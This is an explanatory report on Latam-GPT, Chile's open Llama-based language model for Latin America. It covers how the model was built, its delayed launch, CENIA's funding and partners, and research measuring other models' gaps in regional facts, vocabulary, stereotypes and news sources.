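# Latam-GPT: the open language model that Chile launched for Latin America

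## What Latam-GPT is and how it came to be launched

Latam-GPT is a large language model, a program that generates text. Its makers want it to handle Latin American Spanish and Portuguese, and the region's history, places and customs, better than existing models do. Chile's Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), a non-profit research centre, leads the project with institutions across the region. Its team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a model that the US company Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on Latin American text. Chile's government presented Latam-GPT in Santiago on 10 February 2026, and developers could first download it about three and a half months later.

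In *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who ran an early independent evaluation of Latam-GPT, calls its origin in Meta's Llama the most important fact for interpreting any of its results. The project has not always been clear about this origin. In *LATAM GPT*, its self-description on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, the team promises a model "built entirely in the region". In the model card, the documentation released with the model, the team more exactly describes Latam-GPT as "built on top of Llama 3.1 70B" (reposted by a Hugging Face user as *StudioRose95/aaaaaaaaaaaaa*). The regional claim fits the text and training that the team added, but most of the training happened at Meta.

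### How a language model is made

Before a language model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In the sentence *En 1813 los patriotas sitiaron Chillán* ("In 1813 the patriots besieged Chillán"), a common word such as *los* is normally a single token, while a rarer name like *Chillán* may be split into two or three. The model is a very long calculation that takes the tokens so far and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write, the program picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

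The numbers in that calculation are the weights, or parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion of them. Pretraining sets them, starting from random values. For each position in a huge body of text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose *Chillán* is a single token. A model that gave it a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6, and one that gave it 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.7. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens.

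A language model can reproduce a fact, such as the patriots' siege of Chillán, only if its training text contained such sentences often enough to affect its weights. This is the main technical argument for Latam-GPT. Omar Florez, who leads its pretraining team, argues in *Latam GPT* (2026), a set of slides for a conference in Lima, that Latin American names and dialect words are so rare in general web collections that they provide little training signal.

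Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In a typical sample on Microsoft's catalogue page for the original model, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, the output opens with "I believe the meaning of life is" and continues for several sentences about making other people smile. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a base model to follow instructions. It works in much the same way as pretraining, but the text consists of example requests with good answers. After fine-tuning, the model should answer a question about who besieged Chillán, whereas a base model might just as easily add more quiz questions.

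CENIA started from Meta's base Llama model, not the version Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. It then continued pretraining, which means resuming next-token training on new text, with about 297 billion tokens of mainly regional material. Llama's original pretraining used around 15 trillion tokens, some fifty times as many. Supervised fine-tuning came last. Florez's slides describe the sequence as general knowledge, then target knowledge, then instructions and safety, under the motto "Reuse, do not re-train".

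Training Latam-GPT produces a file of numbers, called weights. In *What is Latam-GPT* (2026), written for Euronews at the launch, De Santos Pascual misleadingly called the model a large database. The project gathered more than eight terabytes of text, but that text is not included with the weights, and nobody can look up a document in them. The model can also produce a fluent but false sentence about Chillán through the same calculation that produces a true one.

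According to the model's Hugging Face card, the weights need about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory at standard precision (two bytes per weight), and the team recommends spreading them over several high-memory processors. In practice, running the model therefore requires a server or the money to rent one, even though anyone can download it.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might include the question "Which city did the patriots besiege in 1813?", and the score might be the share of questions a model answers correctly. A benchmark measures only what its questions cover, and a model can do well on Chilean history but badly on school mathematics, or the reverse. The choice of questions therefore matters for Latam-GPT, which is meant specifically for Latin America.

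### From a test of ChatGPT to a missed September

CENIA's engineers trace the project to an experiment in which they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for the most recent relevant books and novels from Chile. It returned mostly works by Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973, and some of the titles did not exist. "It seemed like it only knew Neruda's work," the CENIA engineer Carlos Aspillaga told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, in *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. By the time that article appeared in 2025, ChatGPT also returned Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso for the same request.

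Reports differ on when development began. *Latin American countries to launch own AI model in September*, a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News, puts the start in January 2023. *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America*, an Associated Press report carried by TelecomLive at the launch in February 2026, describes a two-year effort, which would mean a 2024 start. Both may be right if the first year was spent on exploration.

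The wider public heard of Latam-GPT on 13 February 2025, when CENIA announced it two days after the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies held in Paris on 10 and 11 February (Inria Chile, 2025). CENIA said the model would launch in mid-2025, according to the Agence France-Presse (AFP) story in Buenos Aires Times' *LatAmGPT* (2025). Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, said that the region had no language model of its own and that no single group or country could build one. Aisén Etcheverry, then Chile's science minister, wanted a model that would understand "our idiosyncrasies" as well as speak Spanish or Portuguese.

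Early coverage was unreliable about the planned model. Mexico Business News' *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* reported that the model had 55 trillion parameters, several hundred times as many as any model CENIA later released.

The planned launch then slipped from mid-2025 to September. Chilean officials gave the new date in June, when, as Dunya News also reported, the project still had no dedicated budget and Soto hoped that a demonstration of the system would attract money. The model was not released in September. In late November, *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, described a team still refining the model with court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Lack of money is an obvious possible cause of the delay, though nobody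 in this coverage says so.

### The February ceremony and the June download

The launch took place on 10 February 2026 in Studio 4 of Televisión Nacional de Chile, the public broadcaster. It began with a reading of "El grito", a text by Gabriela Mistral, according to the local station TVR. President Gabriel Boric gave the main speech. He opened with the singer Bad Bunny's appearance at the Super Bowl, which he called a geopolitical act. He then said that AI now shapes language, like it or not, and that Latin Americans should treat that as an opportunity and not a threat, according to La Nación's *Chile*.

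As an example, Boric said that information about the siege of Calais is plentiful, while the siege of Chillán gets far thinner coverage, De Santos Pascual reported. He also claimed a sovereign role for the region, in an AFP dispatch carried by SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026): "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu." Aldo Valle, who had succeeded Etcheverry as science minister, spoke about prejudice, objecting to depictions of Latin America as always "looking the same" in an AFP preview published that morning in Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026). He also warned that a region which only receives AI systems from elsewhere could lose a good part of its traditions.

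The model was not yet available that week, though a reader of the news could easily have concluded that it was. The AFP dispatch in SpaceDaily describes Latam-GPT as an open model that programmers can customise, but a few paragraphs later says it "will be available free of charge" to companies and public institutions. The day after the ceremony, Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) said the first version was expected "in September this year", a date most likely left over from the 2025 schedule. On 12 February, the consultancy Access Partnership's note *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026) still listed among the open questions whether anyone could download the weights, and under what licence.

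Featherless, a company that hosts models for paying customers, dates the repository to 29 May 2026, 108 days after the ceremony (*Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*, 2026). The project announced the release on 1 June, and Araujo's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026) reports that the weights came without benchmark results or the technical report. This is version 1.0, the first Latam-GPT that outsiders could run and test. Boric had left office by then, and an article of 11 June refers to him as the former president (Deslandes, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

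There is little public information about the months in between. In July 2026 the project's Hugging Face page, LatamGPT, listed only two models, version 1.0 of Latam-GPT and Wayra. Wayra does not write text. It estimates perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and has 55 million parameters, which makes it more than a thousand times smaller than Latam-GPT. Florez's slides mention perplexity as a way of ordering training material. The dates on the developer's profile, Hugging Face's *Omar Florez*, suggest that Wayra was online by August 2025.

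There was also a live chat site, Copuchat, named after a Chilean word for gossip. According to Florez, the team used it for six months to collect questions and answers from Latin American users, and about 2,000 of these went into a benchmark. The site did not give users access to the model's weights. CENIA may have shared the model privately with partners, but it did not become public until June, after the presentation in February.

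### What officials said the model was for

Latam-GPT's representatives have consistently said that they are not trying to compete with other AI projects. In June 2025 Chilean officials told Reuters that the model was meant as core technology for applications such as chatbots, not as a direct competitor to ChatGPT. According to *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), a page from Marca Chile, the government's country-branding office, Soto said at the launch that it was an open platform for solutions adapted to different contexts and was not meant to compete with the large global models. In a July 2026 interview with Bove for La Nación, *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, again explained why he did not seek to compete with other initiatives. The project's name undercuts this message because it borrows from ChatGPT's.

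The plan is for CENIA to supply the model's weights to companies, ministries and universities, which would adapt them and build services for the public. People may use these services without ever hearing of Latam-GPT. Version 1.0 can hold a conversation, and the team lists conversational assistance among its intended uses, but officials ruled out a mass-market product of their own.

The first announced customer was Digevo, a Chilean company that planned to use Latam-GPT in customer-service bots for airlines and retailers. Its head, Roberto Musso, told AFP that the model could recognise regional slang, idioms and "even speech rate". A model trained on regional text could plausibly recognise slang and idioms, but version 1.0 processes only text, so other software would have to measure how fast a caller talks.

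Official statements repeatedly mention schools and hospitals. Etcheverry named both in 2025, and at the launch Soto spoke of hospitals with logistical problems or trouble managing medical resources. But in the model card, the team tells developers not to use version 1.0 in health or education without additional controls, and asks for human validation wherever a wrong answer could do serious harm. The two positions are compatible, since scheduling beds is very different from diagnosing patients, but the team leaves it to whoever builds the application to make such uses safe.

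Alejandro Barros, of the University of Chile, told AFP that on its budget Latam-GPT had "no chance" against the major models. His criticism mostly applies to a claim that CENIA's leaders had disowned, that Latam-GPT could compete with those models in general. Aspillaga had told Context that the global models try to cover all the world's knowledge, while the project had picked "a niche where we can actually outperform them". This is still a claim to beat the major models, but only on questions about Latin America, which makes it easier to test.

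By late October 2026, applications built on Latam-GPT were still mostly planned. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported on a new agreement under which Microsoft supplies the project with cloud computing. It said that case studies in education, public services and health were still to come, and that the project had a technical base but not yet a finished application for companies or users.

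## What other language models get wrong about Latin America

Latam-GPT's backers justify the project by pointing to the failings of other models. News stories at the launch called the problem US-centric bias. In a July 2026 interview with Bove, CENIA's Rodrigo Durán said he thinks AI models make more mistakes on questions about Latin America. The complaint covers several faults. A model may lack facts about Peru, use a word from Spain where Chileans use a different one, describe Chileans in clichés, or return articles from Miami when it searches the web for news from Lima.

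Researchers have measured all of these problems, some much better than others. The evidence for missing facts and weak regional vocabulary is good. The evidence for stereotypes is older and more scattered, and the shortage of local news sources begins with ordinary search engines. The research usually compares Latin America with Spain and very rarely with the United States, so most of the measurements cannot show that the bias is specifically US-centric.

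### Why regional words are hard to learn

In any large body of text, a few words are very common and most are very rare. Under Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, the word at rank *r* in the frequency list has a frequency of roughly *C*/*r*, where *C* is the frequency of the most common word. In Spanish that word is *de*, which makes up around 6% of running text, so the word at rank 100,000 has a frequency of about six in ten million.

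Pretraining lowers the average penalty over all tokens, so a word's effect on training depends on how often it appears. If a model learns to give the 100,000th most common word a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.01 wherever it appears, the penalty at those places drops by 3.9, but the average over the whole text drops by only about 0.000002. Raising the probability of *de* by one percent of its value lowers the average about 250 times as much. Slang and the names of regional dishes and small towns are rare, so Florez wants to train on text where they are more common.

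Zipf's law applies everywhere, though, and the names of villages in Castile are rare words too. Latin America's particular disadvantage also depends on how much text each region puts online. The United States and Europe account for more than 78% of the world's web domains, as Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Web search in Latin America*. Some words also vary in meaning between countries. *Guagua* means a baby in Chile and a bus in Cuba, and a model trained mostly on text with one of these meanings will favour it whoever is asking.

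Rare words can still appear many times in a large training set. If a twentieth of Llama's 15 trillion pretraining tokens were Spanish, the 100,000th most common Spanish word would occur about 450,000 times. By this reasoning, a large model should handle well-documented facts about the region almost as well as facts about Spain, but do badly on things few people have written down.

### Missing facts

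The largest test of such facts is LatamQA, from *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026). It has 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 countries, while the next largest collection in the paper's comparison has about 3,300 entries on the region. Two of the nine researchers are affiliated with CENIA, so the test is not fully independent of Latam-GPT.

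The team started from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and followed the links through subcategories to articles. A sociologist reviewed the main subcategories and removed those that had little to do with one particular country, such as one on the Spanish language in general. This left 154,000 articles, many of them still useless for the purpose. The researchers therefore labelled 500 articles by hand as culturally relevant, merely descriptive (a list of songs on an album, say) or irrelevant, and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. Of the articles the classifier marked as relevant, 87.5% were relevant and the rest were descriptive.

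The language model gpt-oss-120b then wrote questions and correct answers from the articles. One question is about which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay traditionally eat *ñoquis* (the 29th). Another is about which group Chileans disparage with the word *flaite*. The team checked 100 answers against the source articles and found nothing made up.

The same language model also wrote the wrong options. This takes little effort, but it is probably the weakest step in the method. If the wrong options are vaguer than the correct one, a model being tested can pick the correct one without knowing the answer. That would raise every model's score, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

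The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions in each country's own language. The Spanish questions about Spain come from a separate set that the researchers built in a similar way.

| Model | Brazil | Spanish-speaking Latin America | Spain | Spain's lead over Spanish-speaking Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-small | 77.0 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 5.8 |
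| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-medium | 82.6 | 83.9 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-430B | 70.8 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 69.6 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-large | 84.3 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
| PatagonIA | 81.5 | 82.0 | 86.9 | 4.9 |
| Latam-GPT | no result | no result | no result | |

All nine models with results did better on Spain, by 6.3 points on average. This is hard to call a US bias, because Chinese models (the two Qwens and Kimi) had the three widest gaps, while the two American models, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, were near the average. The test also has no questions about the United States, so it can't show whether models know that country even better than Spain. Some of the gap may come from the questions themselves, since nobody has established that the ones about Spain are as hard as the others.

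However, LatamQA probably understates how much the models get wrong. Every question comes from a Wikipedia article, and language models are usually trained on Wikipedia. A local festival without an article cannot appear in the test, but under the Zipf argument, models should do worst on such topics.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that models do better when asked in the local language. All nine models did so on the Latin American Spanish questions, but Llama, Qwen3 and Kimi did slightly better on Brazil in English, and Llama scored 80.5% on Spain in English against 76.0% in Spanish. The English questions are machine translations, which may have lowered the other models' English scores by a few points.

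Within the Mistral family, the larger models do better, and the gap with Spain shrinks from 5.8 points to 2.2. Size does not help much across families. Mistral-small beat both Qwen3-430B and Kimi-K2-thinking on Latin America, though the researchers class those two as large models. The choice of training text presumably matters more here than the number of weights.

Of the models in the table, PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, comes closest to testing the regional approach. The paper says that it outperforms neither Mistral-medium nor GPT-4.1-mini. This is correct for Mistral-medium, but in the paper's own figures PatagonIA scores higher than GPT-4.1-mini, by 0.5 points on Spanish-speaking Latin America and 1.5 on Brazil. So specialisation did not harm the model, but it also did not give it the top score on a test about its own region.

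Latam-GPT's row is blank in the March 2026 paper, with a note that results would be added for the official release, which came in June. The closest model with a score is Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of the model that CENIA started from. Its 69.2% suggests that Llama models lacked a good deal of knowledge about the region, although the 70B version would surely score higher. It would be easier for Latam-GPT to improve on its base model than to beat Mistral-large.

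### Regional vocabulary and Indigenous languages

A model that gives the right date for the *ñoquis* may still use Spain's vocabulary when it answers a Chilean. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested this with a database of 934 concepts and 9,057 words, in which local linguists had marked the predominant words in each country. For a car, the database lists *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. Only *coche* is predominant in Spain, while *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* are all predominant in Argentina.

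Kawasaki asked ten models two kinds of question, each time telling the model which country it came from. In the yes–no version, the model had to say whether it usually used a given word for a given thing. In the multiple-choice version, it received the whole list and chose every word it would use.

The multiple-choice score measures how much the model's words overlap with the linguists'. It starts from the Jaccard coefficient *J*, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Some overlap happens by chance, so Kawasaki corrects the score to (*J* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *E* is the overlap expected from random picks. With *s* correct words, *t* chosen words and *N* options, *E* is approximately *st*/(*N*(*s* + *t*) − *st*).

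Suppose a model answers as an Argentine and picks only *coche*, one of the three correct words. *J* is then 0.33. With *s* = 3, *t* = 1 and *N* = 6, *E* is 0.14 and the corrected score is 0.22. If the model also picks *auto*, the score rises to 0.56. A perfect answer scores 1.

No model came near that. GPT-4o had the best overall score, 0.346, while a crude baseline that always picked the first few options scored 0.137. Nine of the ten models did best on Spain, where the average score was 0.380. All ten did worst on Chile, scoring between 0.125 and 0.152, about the same as the baseline's overall score.

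The yes–no results are harder to interpret because some models gave mostly the same answer regardless of the word. Kawasaki scored these answers with F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of predominant words that the model accepts. Claude Haiku 4.5 said no to nearly everything and scored zero for 15 countries, which reveals little about its vocabulary. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave more balanced answers, and both scored lowest for Chile. GPT-4o scored 0.406 for Chile, 0.799 for Spain and at least 0.61 for every other country. Gemini scored 0.465 for Chile, 0.778 for Spain and at least 0.65 for every other country.

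Chile's result is hard to explain with the simple version of the rarity argument. Chile ranks fourth of 21 in the web corpus that Kawasaki used to estimate how much text each country has online, but its vocabulary is among the furthest from Spain's. Equatorial Guinea has the least text and a vocabulary close to Spain's. It came last on average in the yes–no version but third in multiple choice. Across the 21 countries, the amount of text was generally the better predictor of yes–no scores, and distance from Spain's vocabulary the better predictor of multiple-choice scores.

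If this is right, simply adding more Chilean web pages may not help much, because Chileans often write in standard Spanish online and may rarely include the words they use at home. But the analysis has only 21 data points, and Kawasaki warns against a causal reading. The linguists' labels may also have played a part. Ten quite different models all did very badly on one country, so somebody should check the labels for that country.

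A smaller 2025 test by Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, which Kawasaki summarises, also found an advantage for Spain. Nine models answered 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. They recognised the Spanish of Spain and of the River Plate region better than the Andean, Mexican and Central American varieties. Because the test had only ten vocabulary questions, it is a less reliable measure of the size of the problem than Kawasaki's scores.

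The gap is far wider for Indigenous languages. The Inter-American Development Bank's *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas* rates five AI systems on a scale where their performance in Spanish is 10. Quechua averages 3.72, Nahuatl 3.42, Guaraní 2.77, Aymara 2.53 and K'iche' 1.25. Catalan scores 8.58 despite having fewer speakers than Quechua, so the number of speakers does not fully explain the scores. The most likely explanation is the amount of written text. Proprietary systems did about twice as well as open ones in the Indigenous languages, which is a concern for Latam-GPT because it starts from open weights.

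### Stereotypes and public opinion

Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* gives the example of ChatGPT depicting a typical Chilean man in a poncho, with the Andes in the background. This is a single anecdote, and asking for a typical person of any nationality is likely to produce a stereotype. A typical Frenchman might well be shown in a beret. To show that models treat Latin Americans worse, researchers have to compare responses to prompts that differ only in nationality.

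In an experiment that Kerche and colleagues summarise, Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-65B to suggest jobs and salaries for someone in the United States who had just lost a job, and varied the person's nationality and gender. The models suggested lower-paid work for Mexicans, and the lowest median salary of all 20 nationalities. This bias could be harmful, but both models are several generations old and the result may not hold for current ones.

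Two other experiments in the same summary suggest that the models favour rich countries. Manvi and colleagues gave models only the coordinates of places and their distances to nearby landmarks, then asked them to rate the places for qualities such as likeability. The models gave higher ratings to places in higher-income countries. Georgiou found that models use a larger share of positive words when describing countries with high human development. A Latin American reader might reasonably call this prejudice, though it would favour any rich country, such as Norway, as much as the United States.

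There is some direct evidence that language models are US-centric. They mention people, places and cultural products from the United States more often than those of any other country, even when the user writes in a language other than English, according to research reviewed by Kerche and colleagues. Andrés Abeliuk and Vanessa Gaete found that models predict public opinion less accurately for Chile than for the United States (El Ciudadano's *Estudio evidenció que modelos de IA tienen menor precisión* (2026)).

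El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes what is probably the same research. It reports marked differences in how the models represent women, older adults, religious people and those with less schooling. This matters to a company or ministry that wants to replace survey respondents with simulated ones, because the people the models misrepresent are also easy to overlook in other ways. The problem is separate from factual error, since a model could give every date in Chilean history correctly and still be poor at predicting what a retired woman in Temuco thinks about pensions.

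Better access to facts does not necessarily make a model less prone to stereotypes, either. In one experiment that Kerche and colleagues cite, Google's Gemini became slightly more accurate on cultural questions once it could search the web, but also more likely to choose stereotypical answers in tests of whether it would avoid them.

### Whose news a search returns

Many chatbots now search the web for recent events, so their answers depend on the pages they find as well as on their weights. In a paper published in November 2026, Kerche and colleagues compared four language models with the search engines Google, Bing and Yahoo. They turned each of 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries into a question and varied the user's location and language. All the events were from April and May 2025, after the models' training data ended.

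For each response, they calculated the share of news outlets from the country where the event took place. If a system returned eight outlets on a Peruvian strike and three were Peruvian, the share was 37.5%. They then averaged these shares over all responses.

When people searched from their own country in its main language, an average of 41.3% of the outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The language models' shares were lower, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 in between. Google returned the smallest domestic share of the three search engines, and GPT-4o mini's shortfall against Google alone was not statistically significant. In Peru and El Salvador, GPT-4o mini returned more domestic news than Google did.

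Well over half of the outlets were already foreign before any chatbot was involved, so the language models made an existing problem somewhat worse. Countries with more registered websites generally had a higher share of domestic outlets, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged more than 50% across the systems. A foreign outlet could be American, but it could also be a Spanish newspaper or an Argentine one reporting on Chile.

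For questions in English, the models usually drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines did. For questions in Spanish, Portuguese or French (the study included Haiti), GPT-4o mini and Perplexity also drew on a narrower range, but Grok drew on a wider one.

Training a model on more Latin American text, as CENIA did, would not change this by itself, because the sources depend on the search index, its ranking and the software that passes results to the model. A developer who connected Latam-GPT to an ordinary search engine would start with the same foreign articles.

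### How much of the gap remains

None of these researchers tested the strongest models of late 2026, so any estimate for those models is an extrapolation. The news comparison used small or older models from 2024 and 2025, and the salary experiment used even older ones.

The remaining gap is probably small for the kind of facts Wikipedia covers. Mistral-large scored only 2.2 points lower on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America than on questions about Spain, and stronger models may have narrowed the gap further. Mistral-large got about one in seven of the Latin American questions wrong, but it also missed about one in eight of those about Spain, so most of its errors on Latin America have little to do with a preference for Spain.

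Problems with regional vocabulary seem more persistent. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, got the best multiple-choice score in Kawasaki's test, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B. On Chilean words, neither of the newer models scored above 0.152, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. Both are fairly small, and larger models from the same families might do better.

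## Who builds, pays for and governs Latam-GPT

CENIA set out to fill these gaps with help from the rest of the region. It coordinates the project from Santiago, while other institutions have contributed text, expertise, computers, money or just a public endorsement. The published partner counts don't separate these kinds of support, so they are a poor guide to how widely the partners shared the work.

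### CENIA and its finances

The Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA) is an independent non-profit corporation with four founding universities, according to its annual report, *Memoria Año 2024* (2025). Despite its name, it is not a government agency. CENIA is legally separate from the universities, which it considers unusual for a Chilean research centre, and can therefore employ its own staff. It has existed in this form since 8 February 2022, according to a certificate from Chile's civil registry (Servicio de Registro Civil e Identificación, *Certificado de Directorio de Persona Jurídica sin Fines de Lucro*, 2026).

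Most of CENIA's project funding comes from the Chilean state. The national research agency, ANID, supports it with a grant from a programme for scientific centres of excellence. *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (Maldonado, Peña and colleagues, 2021) gives the grant's term as 2021 to 2025. CENIA's *Balance desde enero del 2024 hasta diciembre del 2024* (2025) lists 4.4 billion pesos (about $4.5 million) from ANID, or 77% of the project funds on the books. Google is second, with 676 million pesos (about $700,000) for a project that the accounts do not name.

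CENIA also sells its services. In its third year of operation, it raised $644,000 from companies and public tenders, and more than $300,000 through outreach work. Its corporate partners already included Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Digevo, Latam-GPT's first announced customer, was also a partner and had worked with CENIA for some time before the launch.

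CENIA spent 2.9 billion pesos (about $3 million) in 2024, a third more than in 2023, according to its *Estados de Resultados Integrales* (2026). It ended the year with about 2.3 billion pesos in the bank. It also recorded a loss of 1.1 billion pesos, but that is a poor guide to whether it was short of cash, because its balance sheet carries grants as liabilities.

Hiring was a more obvious problem. In its annual report, CENIA describes heavy turnover among its full-time researchers and difficulty finding strong replacements. It planned to have five staff researchers the following year, up from three, and six postdoctoral researchers, up from four. CENIA had a separate, better established engineering team, but with so few researchers it needed outside experts.

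### What each partner contributed

By March 2025, CENIA had partners in more than ten countries and had set up three working groups. The data group collected text on the region's history, geography, art, politics and economy. The alignment group prepared examples for adapting the pretrained model to the interests of different Latin American communities. The evaluation group wrote benchmarks to compare Latam-GPT with general models such as ChatGPT.

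In the report, CENIA names the University of Chile, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, the Mexican research institute INAOE and Chile's Library of the National Congress as partners, but does not assign them to groups. The library presumably donated data, since it mainly holds documents, while the universities could have supplied text, specialists or both.

AWS provided the cloud computers on which the team trained the first model, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). Luis Chiruzzo, an engineering professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic, also took part in the project. The University of Tarapacá, in the far north of Chile, invested in a computing centre for later versions. Members of the public also contributed by writing questions and answers on the chat site Copuchat.

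The development bank CAF, which lends to governments across Latin America and the Caribbean, contributed money and helped present the model in February. There is no sign that it did any of the engineering.

The Chilean science ministry (MinCiencia) was mainly a political supporter. Its handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, describes a strategic alliance with CENIA and lists Latam-GPT among the projects that fit Chile's national AI policy. CENIA also influenced the ministry. Its director, Álvaro Soto, was one of the experts who updated that policy in 2024, and he and Rodrigo Durán also advised ministry committees.

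TVR says various other states in the region collaborated, but does not name them in its list of backers. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, became a supporter through an agreement with CENIA. Latam-GPT is to assist education ministries and UNESCO's regional AI observatory under the agreement, according to Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards*. The agreement may bring the model users, but it doesn't make UNESCO one of its builders.

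*ILIA 2025*, an edition of the Latin American AI index from the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC), includes a case study of the model. This is weaker support than it appears because CENIA leads the index.

Data Observatory, a Chilean technology centre, has the least clear role of the partners. Access Partnership names it as one of the five organisations that presented Latam-GPT, alongside CENIA, CAF, AWS and the government, but does not say what it did. It may have worked on the data, as its name suggests, or only backed the launch.

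### Why the partner counts disagree

Sources give different numbers of partners. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, March 2026) gave a figure of 33 institutional alliances. Reports of the launch three weeks earlier had credited more than 60 institutions.

| Source | Date | Institutions | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENIA | March 2025 | no total | more than 10 | no total |
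| Access Partnership | February 2026 | more than 60 | no total | close to 200 |
| IntelliNews | February 2026 | more than 60 | 8 | nearly 200 |
| Rivero | March 2026 | 33 alliances | 15 | more than 200 |
| TeleSemana | October 2026 | about 60 | 15 | no total |

The model card that came with version 1.0 in mid-2026 gives an even higher figure of more than 75 institutions. These totals must count different things, because the consortium can't have shrunk by half in three weeks, more than doubled by June and then lost 15 members by October.

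Rivero's 33 alliances are probably formal agreements with CENIA, while the figures of 60 and above probably include any institution that helped. If so, about half of the institutions took part without a formal alliance. Some descriptions mention more than 30 institutions in eight countries. That count is close to Rivero's and could come from an earlier version of the same list. IntelliNews most likely combined the eight countries from that count with the 60 institutions from another. The October figure may repeat the one CENIA announced at the launch.

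Rivero counts 15 countries participating in the project but 20 Latin American countries, plus Spain, represented in the training text. The team can collect documents about a country without a partner there, so a country's presence in the text does not mean that anyone there joined the project.

None of the partner totals distinguishes between a library that provided thousands of documents and a ministry that only allowed its logo to be used. A list of partners with each one's role and joining date would resolve most of the uncertainty.

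### What the $550,000 budget leaves out

The reported budget for Latam-GPT is $550,000. About $300,000 came from CENIA, and CAF committed the other $250,000, according to Rivero, who describes it as initial funding. Since ANID provides most of CENIA's project money, the Chilean state probably paid for part of CENIA's share.

Latam-GPT's $550,000 budget is too small to be the full cost. Divided among 200 specialists, it comes to $2,750 each, with nothing left for computing. CENIA alone spent about 2 billion pesos (roughly $2 million) on salaries and fees in 2024, nearly four times that budget. Some of those employees worked on the model, and the partner universities presumably kept paying their own staff.

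The budget also leaves out much of the hardware. CENIA trained early versions on its own servers. During the period covered by the 2024 annual report, it bought another server for $184,365 and spent about $40,000 on equipment to connect its machines. Part of CENIA's $300,000 may have paid for these purchases, but the University of Tarapacá's computing centre must be separate from the budget, because even the lower estimate of the centre's cost is eight times as large. CENIA and Rivero put that cost at $10 million, and IntelliNews puts it at $4.5 million.

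Neither Rivero nor IntelliNews reports how much AWS charged for cloud services or how much it provided for free. The budget also excludes what Meta spent to train Llama, an expense CENIA did not have to repeat.

In October 2026 Microsoft added $250,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service, under a two-year memorandum. The amount equals CAF's contribution, but the credits are less flexible than cash because CENIA can spend them only on Azure, where TeleSemana reports that the model already runs, and only until February 2027. They could help keep Latam-GPT online, but CENIA can't use them to pay linguists to check its answers.

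The $550,000 is therefore best understood as money that CENIA and CAF set aside for the project, on top of staff and machines that others were already paying for. It is hard to trace because CENIA's 2024 accounts have no separate line for Latam-GPT or CAF, although they have one for Google. CAF may have contributed after 2024, since officials were still looking for money in June 2025.

### Who makes the decisions

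CENIA's board meets twice a year to review the centre's progress, budget and strategy for the next period. According to the annual report, the board has seven members: one from each of the four founding universities, one from Chilean industry, one representing the principal researchers, and the director. A certificate from the Servicio de Registro Civil e Identificación lists eight people, but its information dates from 2022. CENIA describes no board seat for partners in other countries, though the model is meant for the whole region.

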